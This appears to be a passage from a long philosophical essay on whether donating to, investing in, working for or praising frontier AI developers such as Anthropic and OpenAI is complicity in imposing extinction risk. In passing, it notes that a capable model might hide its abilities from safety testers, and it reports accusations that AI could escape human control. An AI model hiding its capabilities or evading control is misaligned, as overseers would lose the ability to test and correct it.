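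AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects that calculations like this look mathematical but hide how little anyone knows. That is a fair objection to the 0.1, which nobody can measure. But the calculation is still useful for showing that a contribution too small to measure can matter enormously. Even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction comes to 8,000 expected deaths. Häggström also gives that figure, but is reluctant to base a moral prohibition on it, because multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can justify almost anything. A one-in-a-thousand risk is not that small. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, so the average American runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying in traffic over eight or nine years, and people spend a lot of money making traffic safer.

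We would also have to weigh the 8 million deaths against the lives the developer's technology saves and any reduction it brings about in the risk from other companies. Suppose the developer's own models add 0.3 percentage points to the risk, while its safety research and its influence on rivals and lawmakers remove 0.4. The company then saves 8 million lives on average. If its research and influence remove only 0.2, it causes 8 million deaths on average. So the company's supporters and critics could agree about nearly everything it does and still disagree about whether, on average, it saves millions of people or kills them.

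### Why a ban on all risk would forbid driving

Almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights can be and still count as a violation. If any chance counts, nobody may drive through an inhabited town. A threshold that permits smaller risks would avoid this result, but it needs a justification. In a passage quoted in *Risk* (2007), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the subject, Nozick noted that believers in rights think stealing even a penny or a pin violates them, so they need a reason to treat tiny probabilities differently from tiny thefts. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) concludes that a right against risk seems untenable unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

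Another solution is to let people impose risks on others if they pay for any damage. Nozick thought we could forbid people from taking risks whose damage they couldn't pay for, such as driving uninsured, as long as we compensated them for what they lost through the ban. This works fairly well for cars, but it cannot work for extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or be paid.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has a better explanation of why driving is acceptable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, each of us has a right not to be put at risk, but others may override it as part of a fair exchange that works to our advantage. You and I endanger each other by driving, but we are both better off than if neither of us could drive. The exchange is much less equal with frontier AI, because a few thousand people endanger billions, most of whom could never endanger them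 in return. Many of those billions stand to gain from AI, so the exchange isn't wholly one-sided, but they have hardly any influence over its terms.

Contractualists reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints never add up to outweigh a large one. For example, we may not kill Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort. For the same reason, a contractualist would consider what each person stands to lose rather than the total of 8 million deaths.

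Contractualists disagree about whether to assess people's complaints against a risk before or after its outcome is known. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) considers ten million people who live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of serious injury from falling debris. Beforehand, each person's complaint is tiny, and travellers would lose a great deal if we grounded the planes. Afterwards, debris will practically certainly have seriously injured somebody, and that person's complaint is greater than any traveller's. Assessing complaints afterwards therefore appears to forbid flying, along with much of ordinary life.

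Those who judge afterwards need not condemn AI developers, because falling debris hits people one at a time, whereas extinction would kill everyone at once. If the chance of extinction is one in a thousand, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it kills nobody. Endörfer gives a complaint its full weight only when somebody is nearly certain to suffer the harm, and allows that even those who judge afterwards might discount it when the harm is less likely. Both kinds of contractualist can therefore end up asking whether a person could reasonably object to a one-in-a-thousand risk of death in return for what AI may bring. A healthy teenager probably could, but a patient whose disease AI might cure in time could object just as reasonably to a delay.

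Rahul Kumar, whom Endörfer quotes, would permit air travel if airlines take due care and anyone they injure can claim compensation. AI developers could not compensate anyone for extinction, so much depends on the care they take. Häggström argues that their safety tests fall short because no set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, a capable model might hide its abilities from the testers, and the testers have to run the model before they know whether running it is safe.

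Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, proposes that a risk can wrong someone it never harms because it reduces their autonomy. A hidden trap in a field takes away the option of walking there safely, even from someone who never goes near it. Kenneth Simons raised a good objection in a 2018 review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. If a surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient, and it could kill him at any moment whatever he does, none of his choices has become less safe than the others, but the surgeon has plainly wronged him. The risk of extinction is like the sponge, since nobody can avoid it by living differently. A simpler explanation is that people have a claim against anyone who risks their lives without a good enough reason. This explains both the sponge and the trap.

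### Consent

Developers did not ask eight billion people for permission to build frontier AI, and could not have. Häggström accepts that if everyone had a veto, no large project would go ahead. In his later essay *Full speed ahead!*, he asks instead for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. No existing institution could collect that consent, and a majority cannot consent for the rest. Still, we accept that a government may approve a nuclear power station over the objections of some people who live nearby, if they had a fair chance to oppose it. The law lets AI companies train their models, but most of the people at risk have no vote in the countries that make that law.

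The lack of consent does not by itself make building frontier AI wrong. If a wildfire is moving towards a town, firefighters may burn a strip of land in its path without asking every resident, even though their own fire might get out of control, because doing so makes the town safer. It would be different if they lit the fire to clear land for a profitable shopping centre, even one that the whole town would enjoy. Consent matters much more when somebody endangers people to benefit them than when somebody reduces a danger they already face. Developers can defend their work as benefiting people or as reducing an existing danger.

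### Whether the benefits are large enough

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom supposes that people have 40 years left on average, and that with the diseases of ageing cured they would have about 1,400. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when:

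(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be about 33 per cent. On Bostrom's daily figure, the 8 million expected deaths in the earlier example equal about 47 days of ordinary deaths. A company that ended disease two months sooner could claim to have prevented more deaths than that.

This is a serious reply to anyone who thinks that no benefit could justify a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but a weaker defence of a company that is racing today. The figure of 97 per cent comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever, and the world could also wait. A year's delay would lead to at most 62 million deaths, equivalent to just under 0.8 percentage points of extinction risk. If a year of extra safety work cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9, waiting would save more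 lives than it lost. In his fuller models, which include delay, Bostrom finds that waiting is better in many cases where the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years.

Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive, leaving future generations for later work. Counting them changes the result completely. Häggström cites an older, deliberately cautious estimate by Bostrom that 10 quadrillion people could still live on Earth, and a 0.1-percentage-point risk to that many people is 10 trillion expected deaths. Even if only living people count, the comparison with surgery is awkward because surgeons need the patient's consent, and Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent.

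### Whether a careful developer makes everyone safer

A developer that lowers the total risk has a much better defence, because it resembles the firefighters. Carlsmith and most other worried supporters rely on this defence.

The history of the industry is not encouraging. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the good of humanity, OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group may have been sincere, but each added a competitor to the race. Nielsen (2025) also worries that much alignment work brings catastrophic capabilities sooner, because the greatest danger lies in the power of the technology and not only in losing control of it. None of this proves that any one company has made things worse, since the race might have been just as fast, and less careful, without it. But a company that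 uses this defence to justify putting everyone at risk ought to have good evidence for it, not just a plausible story about its influence.

People who think the danger is negligible can therefore reject the argument from risk at the start. But anyone who thinks the danger is substantial, and doesn't expect waiting to cause more deaths than it prevents, should accept that a developer wrongs people unless it reduces the total risk and takes proper care with the part it creates.

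### What the developer's defence does for its supporters

A justification generally extends to people who knowingly help, so if a developer is justified in building frontier AI, its supporters are not complicit in a wrong by helping it do so. But a justification covers particular acts, not everything a company does. If the firefighters who protect a town also burn down a farmer's barn because it spoils their view, a shopkeeper who knowingly sells them the fuel may share responsibility for the barn. Similarly, a developer might be justified in training a powerful model to study its dangers, but not in releasing it before the study is finished. Its supporters could then be seriously to blame for the release, though not for the training. Anyone who defends a developer on the grounds that it lowers the total risk has to keep checking that it still does.

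A developer's excuse does not pass to supporters who know better, and developers may have less of an excuse than they suppose. Häggström warns against treating every explanation of a developer's conduct as an excuse. Commercial pressure and the belief that rivals would do the same may explain why a company takes a risk without making it less blameworthy. Not intending the harm does not excuse a developer either. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, discuss civilian AI that armies later use, and argue that developers are answerable for any use they could reasonably have foreseen. They add that taking steps to make such a use less likely might absolve a developer. If so, safety work can count in a developer's favour even when it fails, as long as it was a serious attempt and proportionate to the danger.

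### If the catastrophe never happens

Before the Manhattan Project tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, some of its physicists had wondered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the question and thought it very unlikely, but they wrote in their report that further work on it was "highly desirable". We now know it could not have happened, so in one sense there was never any danger. The physicists didn't know that, and it seems right to judge them by the evidence they had. Oberdiek takes this view of risk in general, according to Simons's review for Jotwell.

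If that is correct, a developer that takes an unjustified risk with everyone's lives acts wrongly, and a supporter who knowingly helps is complicit in taking that risk, whatever the outcome. Even if superintelligence turns out to be easy to control, people who thought they were taking a 10 per cent risk with everyone's lives will still have taken it.

Moral luck still affects what else they are responsible for, as it did with the two drunk drivers. If two investors back equally reckless companies and one company kills a million people, only one investor helped to cause those deaths. But when supporters decide what to do, they control only whether they join the gamble, not which company is unlucky.

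A good outcome may distort people's judgement more than a disaster would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge that has to carry one very heavy load and has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the bridge holds. The people who sent the load across will be tempted to say they were right, but the outcome doesn't show that the risk was justified.

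## Giving and taking money

A frontier AI developer that risks other people's lives needs money to do so. If it is doing wrong, its donors, investors and paying customers have all helped, but some have helped far more than others. Some of its shareholders have never given it any money.

| Kind of payment | Typical size | When it usually comes | Control it brings | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
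| Grant | Millions of dollars | Before the developer has anything to sell | Whatever the donor can negotiate, such as a board seat | Research that no customer or investor is paying for yet |
| Early investment | Tens or hundreds of millions | Before the first product | Often votes, and sometimes a say in who joins the board | Hiring the first staff and training the first models |
| Later purchase of new shares | Anything from a hundred dollars to billions | Once the business is established | Very little, except for the largest buyers | Bigger data centres and more powerful models |
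| Subscription | A few hundred dollars a year | Once there is a product | None, beyond the freedom to cancel | Running the service, and proof of demand |

Money given early usually does more than the same amount given later. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, which paid for starting the company. Its share listing in November 2026 raised more than 600 times as much, so an investor who put $124 million into it would have supplied less than 0.2% of the total.

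Even a small subscription also helps the company to raise money. In a May announcement from Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC (2026), Anthropic's finance chief Krishna Rao said that new funding would help the company to serve "historic demand" and "stay at the research frontier". Investors were presumably more willing to fund both because the company already had so many customers.

Donors sometimes try to pay only for the safe part of a developer's work, but this is hard because the developer can shift its own money in response. Suppose a developer plans to spend $5 million of its own money on safety research, and a donor offers $5 million for the same purpose. The developer can accept, leave its safety budget at $5 million, and spend the money it saved on training a larger model. In effect, the donor has paid for the larger model, whatever the two agreed on paper. An earmarked gift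 works as intended only if it pays for something the developer would not have done without it.

### Buying shares from another shareholder

When a company issues new shares, the buyer's money goes to the company. Investors call this a primary investment. In a secondary purchase, the buyer gets existing shares from another shareholder, who keeps the money. Someone who buys Anthropic shares on the Nasdaq today is almost certainly making a secondary purchase, so Anthropic receives none of the money directly.

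The history of one large stake in Anthropic includes both kinds of investment. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading donor to effective altruism. In 2022 it paid $500 million for about 8 per cent of Anthropic, in non-voting shares. This was a primary investment, and it made up most of the $580 million Anthropic raised in that round. FTX collapsed that year, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

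In March 2024, the administrators of the bankrupt exchange FTX arranged to sell about two-thirds of its Anthropic stake for $884 million, more than two and a half times what FTX had paid for that part. According to Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares*, the largest buyer, a company tied to the Abu Dhabi government, agreed to pay nearly $500 million. Unchained (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, lists the Ford Foundation among the smaller buyers and reports that the administrators planned to use the proceeds to repay creditors. Anthropic received none of the $884 million, because FTX had already paid Anthropic for those shares.

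A secondary purchase can still help a company indirectly. Demand for the shares holds up their price, and a company with expensive shares can raise money and pay its staff more cheaply. But one buyer has very little effect. Suppose someone spends $10,000 on existing shares and this raises the company's total value by $10,000. If the company later issues new shares worth 1 per cent of its value, it will raise about $100 more. A primary investment of the same size would have given it the full $10,000. For the same reason, someone who sells their shares in protest takes almost nothing away from the company.

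Secondary buyers matter more as a group than individually. Few people would fund a start-up if they could never sell their shares, so the prospect of later buyers helps persuade early investors.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $30 million over three years. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the grant-making organization of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. OpenAI was then a charity that mostly worked on advancing AI research.

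According to Open Philanthropy's (2017) account of the grant, OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend as it liked. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy hoped this partnership would make OpenAI's work safer, and wrote that the case for the grant depended on it, not just on what the money would pay for. It thought that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years and that, if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for work on alignment and future policy problems.

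Some critics thought the grant mattered to OpenAI as an endorsement, not as money. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that if the sum was still too small to matter much to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting the public backing of a funder known for worrying about AI risk. Open Philanthropy agreed that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. Still, $10 million a year can be useful to an organization that could survive without it, so the grant may well have provided both money and respectability.

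Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, worked at OpenAI and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It had relied largely on its technical advisers in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading organizations of the kind it wanted to work with. That judgement may still have been right, and few people would now deny that both were leading organizations. But a donor deciding whether a developer deserves support should also ask people who don't work there.

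It is hard to say whether the grant achieved its aim, because boards deliberate in private and outsiders cannot tell what OpenAI would have done without Karnofsky. He was one of only four directors by early 2018, according to OpenAI, so his seat gave him real influence. In a later interview, he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has done more harm than good by speeding up AI and adding to the hype. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more of a business, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

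Open Philanthropy had planned to decide after three years whether to renew its grant, based on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing risk or the partnership was helping it become one. The test was sensible, but OpenAI would have received the full $30 million before anyone applied it. Karnofsky's influence ended when he left OpenAI's board, but OpenAI kept whatever it had built with the money.

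### Jaan Tallinn's investment in Anthropic

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, became convinced in 2009 that AI might destroy humanity, and later invested in it. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's $124 million first funding round. In a 2023 interview with Semafor, *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he said his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care".

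If Tallinn replaces an indifferent investor, the company has the same amount of money and a more worried shareholder. This helps only if the shareholder can change what the company does. Tallinn didn't join Anthropic's board, but he argued for giving a seat to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher at Open Philanthropy whom he trusted to represent his concerns.

Tallinn had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He liked the idea of a company focused on safety, but saw creating another competitor as "proliferation". By 2023 he had decided that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had published an open letter asking developers to pause for six months, and Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign it. Anthropic said it never signed petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but wasn't sure that anyone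 should be doing such dangerous work.

Tallinn's alarm has since grown. In December 2026 he told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people fail to keep AI under control, according to Dina's *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training* (2026). He wanted to halt training but let people keep using existing models. International Business Times' *Control AI Or Risk 'Extinction In The Next Few Years'* (2026) adds that he warned about recursive self-improvement. Meanwhile, his stake in Anthropic has made him a billionaire, according to Forbes.kz's *How Anthropic Made One of Its First Investors a Billionaire* (2026, in Russian).

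Critics have asked Tallinn, the early investor mentioned above, why someone so worried about AI would invest in it. His policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that the criticism has some force, but says a world in which he had declined to invest doesn't seem obviously better to him. Part of his defence is that others would have supplied the money. His more interesting argument is that the shares pay off when he most needs them to. If AI progresses slowly, they may be worth little, but there will be more time to make the technology safe. If it progresses quickly, they will soar in value just when safety work becomes urgent.

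This is a good argument for owning AI shares but a weaker one for buying them from the company. Buying them from existing shareholders would provide similar insurance without funding the race, though early investors rarely have that option. The insurance also works badly if the money comes too late. Tallinn has admitted that shares in private companies are hard to sell, which is a serious problem if AI arrives very soon. Anthropic's listing should eventually solve this, but he now thinks humanity may have only a few years left.

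The computer scientist Wei Dai also had an opportunity to invest in Anthropic but turned it down. Dai did not want to signal approval of its plans or get involved in something that seemed likely to raise the risk of extinction, and feared becoming biased in the company's favour.

Moskovitz, who was also an early investor in Anthropic, has tried to avoid profiting from it. He and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025, according to the article that Jacobine quotes, and their spokesman would not say which one. Moskovitz told the Times that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. Giving away the stake is a good answer to anyone who thinks he invested out of greed. But Anthropic had received his money years earlier, so the transfer did not reduce his contribution.

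### The money that flows back

Anthropic's success has also made its founders and staff very rich, and many of them plan to give much of their wealth away. Each of the seven founders held about 240 million shares before the listing, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, reported. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their holdings. At the offer price of $83 a share, that comes to:

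7 × 240,000,000 × $83 × 0.8 ≈ $112 billion

*Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) gives the same total. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so much of this money has yet to arrive.

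Some of it will probably go to groups that work on AI safety, including groups whose job is to scrutinize Anthropic. Some will go to causes unrelated to AI. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to expand. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings inspired many effective altruists, told Pollard that this was a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty.

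### Whether the money is tainted

If building frontier AI is wrong, a charity that accepts Anthropic shares benefits from a wrong. Refusing the money for that reason alone, as some people would, seems too strict. Benefiting from a wrong is different from contributing to it, as Gardner's example of the roads built by slave labour showed. A family that needs $1,000 for food does not need it any less because the donor worked for an AI company. If the charity refuses, the danger from AI stays the same, and the family goes hungry unless the donor finds another charity.

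Stolen money has a rightful owner, so the administrators of FTX were right to use its Anthropic shares to repay creditors rather than to buy malaria nets. But a developer that risks everyone's lives has not taken its profits from anyone in particular, so there is nobody to return them to. Spending them on people in need may be the best remaining use.

A better argument for refusing is that accepting gifts can help the company in future. Many idealistic people find a job at a frontier developer more attractive if they can give away a fortune. Shultz (2026) reports in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that Anthropic encourages new employees to commit some of their shares to charity. If every respected charity refused the shares, the company might find it harder to recruit such people. But one charity refusing alone would hardly affect recruitment, and it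 would give up money that could save lives.

Gifts can also improve a donor's reputation. The philosopher Alice Crary has accused big AI companies of "reputation-laundering on an unprecedented scale". In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that AI billionaires have bought intellectual credibility by funding research institutes. Crary thinks these institutes distracted people from the harm AI does now by making the building of superhuman AI look like philanthropy.

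One of Crary's examples is the Future of Life Institute, which received $14 million from Elon Musk. But the institute asked AI developers to pause in 2023, so money from people with a stake in AI does not always buy goodwill towards AI companies. The accusation that donations buy goodwill is more plausible when a company can advertise its gifts. A charity can avoid much of the problem by accepting money without praising the donor or lending its name to a company's publicity.

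### Dependence and silence

A charity might become reluctant to criticize Anthropic even if it would never endorse the company. Abraham Rowe, who was leaving a job to start a new charity, wrote in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (Rowe, 2026) about how the expectation of money was affecting effective altruism. Rowe had felt a similar unease roughly six months before FTX collapsed, and had written but never published a post about it.

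Rowe expected the new money to do good overall, and did not accuse Anthropic of anything like FTX's fraud. The post was about how the money was affecting the people around it. Rowe had been offered jobs that were supposedly valuable and paid far more than necessary, but seemed to bring the world no clear benefit. Rowe also faced daily pressure to move to San Francisco, supposedly to have 10 to 1,000 times as much influence over the future. Many people Rowe knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good. Rowe was troubled to find some of the offers tempting.

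One reader replied that the people urging Rowe to move might simply disagree about where someone could do the most good, and that debating particular projects would be better than debating a general mood. This is partly fair, since Rowe admitted not knowing how reliable these feelings were, and one person's unease is weak evidence about a whole movement. Others have welcomed the new wealth. Reardon, who is starting a project to revive effective altruist groups, predicts that it will bring new ventures and greater ambition, although he concedes that AI may be a bubble.

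Easy money can also change who joins a movement. *The funding conversation we left unfinished* (jenn, 2025) describes complaints from 2022, when FTX was funding effective altruism generously, that people were pretending to share the movement's concerns to get grants. Someone who joined for the money is unlikely to risk losing it by criticizing the funders.

In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said more directly that groups were afraid of losing funding if they criticized Anthropic, but he named none. The claim is believable, and a group with this fear would hardly want to be named. But without names the claim is hard to check. Some groups may be quiet because they think well of the company, and others may be more afraid than they need to be. Moskovitz, the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, has said publicly that Anthropic should slow down, so the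 groups he funds can probably say so too.

A charity that hands out bed nets can ignore AI without neglecting its work, but a group that tests Anthropic's models or advises governments on how to regulate them fails at its job if it holds back criticism. That group has much more reason to refuse money from people who own Anthropic shares, or at least to publish how much of its income comes from them.

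The usual precaution is to have many donors. Open Philanthropy was often hesitant to provide too large a share of any one organization's budget, and Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a charity for wild animals, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. But having many donors works less well if they all own shares in the same company. Suppose a watchdog gets 10 per cent of its budget from each of six Anthropic employees. It could survive losing any one of them, but if the share price halved and all six halved their gifts, it would lose 30 per cent of its income at once.

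The watchdog might even cause the fall, for instance by persuading a government to stop Anthropic from training its next model. It would then have a financial reason to fail at its work, even if all six donors were honest and welcomed criticism. It could protect itself by asking for several years' money in advance and selling any shares the day they arrive.

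## Endorsing, recommending and praising a developer

A supporter can help a developer without giving it money, because praise lends the company some credibility. An engineer with offers from several rich companies may choose the one that people she respects speak well of. A hospital that cannot inspect an AI model itself may rely on the developer's reputation, and so may a lawmaker deciding whose advice on AI to trust.

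A good reputation can also shield a company from criticism. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes and that OpenAI had received most of them. Anthropic may have deserved some of this leniency, but a company seen as the careful one will probably get the benefit of the doubt even when it doesn't deserve it.

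A developer's reputation also matters in Washington. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that the company sent a draft bill to a few congressional offices because policymakers had wanted to know what its proposals would look like as a bill. Anyone who assures a senator's staff that Anthropic can be trusted may therefore be building support for legislation that Anthropic helps to write.

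### From praising an act to vouching for a company

Praising a single act commits a person to very little. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026), the blogger Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for regularly publishing reports on the dangers of its models. Mowshowitz had expected little from the reports, but found that they revealed a lot that Anthropic did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. Mowshowitz called the latest one moderately good news, assuming the company hadn't silently left out the worst. Readers learn from this what the company did well and what Mowshowitz still doubts. Such praise may also do some good, because a company that gets no credit for admitting its mistakes has less reason to admit the next ones.

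People can also take a company's side in one dispute. The Pentagon listed Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. More than two dozen former officials, academics and technology experts then wrote to Congress about the decision, according to Gizmodo. In June, about 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse an export-control order against some of Anthropic's models, The Next Web reported. Someone could sign both letters and still think Anthropic should not be building frontier AI.

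Ranking a company above its rivals shows which is better, but not whether any of them is safe. A food inspector could truthfully call a restaurant the cleanest in town even if it regularly gives its customers food poisoning. A ranking is useful to people who will support one of the companies anyway, such as an engineer who is determined to make AI models more powerful and is only deciding where to work. It could do harm if it persuades someone to support a company when they would otherwise have supported none.

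Someone who recommends a job is asking a particular person to do particular work, so they are accountable for its likely effects. Those effects depend on the job as well as the company. Protecting a dangerous model from theft is worth doing no matter who built it, so a careers adviser might recommend a security job at a developer they consider reckless.

Vouching for a company as a whole is the broadest endorsement, because it covers decisions the speaker hasn't seen and others the company hasn't made yet. To do this responsibly, the speaker needs to know how the company behaves when caution conflicts with its commercial interests, and few outsiders know that. Listeners can also easily mistake narrower praise for a general endorsement. A friend who hears "Their research on monitoring models is excellent" may tell someone else "she says they're the safe ones".

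### How much a listener can learn from praise

Suppose a listener thinks a company is 50 per cent likely to be safe. A speaker who praises 90 per cent of safe companies and 60 per cent of unsafe ones now praises this one. Out of 100 companies like it, 50 would be safe, and the speaker would praise 45 of those. The speaker would also praise 30 of the 50 unsafe ones. The chance that a company is safe, given that the speaker praised it, is:

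45 ÷ (45 + 30) = 0.6

So the praise should raise the listener's estimate only from 50 per cent to 60. If the speaker would have praised the company just as readily had it been unsafe, the estimate should not rise above 50 per cent at all, however sincere the speaker is. Other speakers would have different effects:

| Chance of praising a safe company | Chance of praising an unsafe company | Listener's estimate after praise | Listener's estimate after silence |
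|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% | 91% | 34% |

The speaker in the last row praises only half of the safe companies, but that speaker's praise is the strongest evidence of safety because the speaker hardly ever praises unsafe ones.

Speakers do the most damage when listeners overestimate how discriminating they are. Suppose a speaker praises 60 per cent of unsafe companies but a listener thinks the figure is 10 per cent. The listener's estimate that the praised company is safe will then rise to 90 per cent when it should be 60, even if the speaker has said nothing false. People whom others trust on AI safety therefore have a duty to be discriminating. Before praising a developer, they should ask what would have led them to withhold that praise. If they can't think of anything plausible, they should keep quiet or admit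 that they are simply fans. If they own shares in the company, they should disclose that so listeners can allow for it.

Praise from several people is stronger evidence than praise from one only if they judged the company independently. Suppose each speaker praises 90 per cent of safe companies and 60 per cent of unsafe ones, and the listener initially thinks a company is as likely to be safe as unsafe. If ten such speakers each looked into the company independently and all praised it, the listener could be about 98 per cent confident that it was safe. If nine of them merely repeated what the first one said, the figure would be 60 per cent, the same as for one speaker. AI safety is a small field in which many people read the same blogs and hear the same rumours, so their shared opinion of a company is probably much weaker evidence than the number of people who hold it suggests.

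### The 80,000 Hours job board

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic on its job board for years. In May 2023 Remmelt Ellen, a critic of both companies, wrote to 80,000 Hours staff to object to the listings. He published the complaint nine months later.

Some of the jobs had little to do with safety, such as IT support and software engineering at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic. The board introduced its listings as "handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems", and repeated Anthropic's description of itself as an AI safety and research company. It did not warn readers that the two companies had sped up the race. Ellen suspected that at least half of the readers knew little of this history, and feared that the companies would use their safety research as advertising, to fend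 off stricter rules and attract more idealistic engineers.

80,000 Hours took down one engineering job that had come to look more like work on making models more capable, but kept most of the others. Benjamin Hilton explained on its behalf in February 2024 that a job at a leading AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. He had written earlier that people learn a great deal at such companies, make impressive connections and gain a credential, because the companies "have excellent reputations more widely". This is sensible careers advice, but it is slightly circular as a moral defence, because the companies owe part of their reputation to respected advisers who send people there.

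One person asked Ellen whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Ellen replied that if safety staff had no hope of keeping up with the race, and their role was close to ceremonial, the companies should not hire them and should be open about their recklessness. Others doubted that the work was ceremonial, and added that worried staff could at least see what was going on and blow the whistle if necessary.

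In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) accused OpenAI of manipulativeness and recklessness, but thought the case against listing Anthropic was somewhat less clear. The person who runs the job board agreed that OpenAI had been significantly manipulative, and no longer trusted it to prioritise preventing an existential catastrophe. But the board was meant to point people to jobs where they could do good or gain useful experience, and was never meant to endorse organisations. By July 2024, the board listed only information security and direct safety jobs at OpenAI.

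The organisation's stated policy is not to list jobs that make models more capable. It also will not list a job it considers harmful on the grounds that its reader might do less harm there than someone else, an idea the job board's manager called "too morally fraught to propose to a stranger". It will not list a job that a person would have to do badly to do good. However, it might list a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse, if it expected its own readers to make the world better.

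This policy answers many of Ellen's complaints, but it weakens the claim that a listing is not an endorsement. A newspaper that prints any advertisement doesn't vouch for them, but a job board that leaves out jobs it considers harmful implies that it has checked the rest. The board is therefore recommending the job, even if it may not be endorsing OpenAI. It should be able to defend each listing, including its belief that its readers will do better than the average recruit, which flatters them and is hard to test.

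### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics publicly contradicted people who vouch for the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its signatories accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself warns could concentrate power and escape human control. They also said that it used "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation.

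The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, alongside the statement, the centre accused Anthropic of presenting recursive self-improvement to investors as one of its main advantages, dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. The total passed 1,000 within a week. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Christopher Kutz, who wrote about the Dresden airmen, also signed, as did the moral philosophers Jeff McMahan, Peter Railton, R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny. But in the text the signatories accuse only the company and do not mention complicity, so we cannot infer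 what any of them thinks of someone who works for Anthropic or recommends it.

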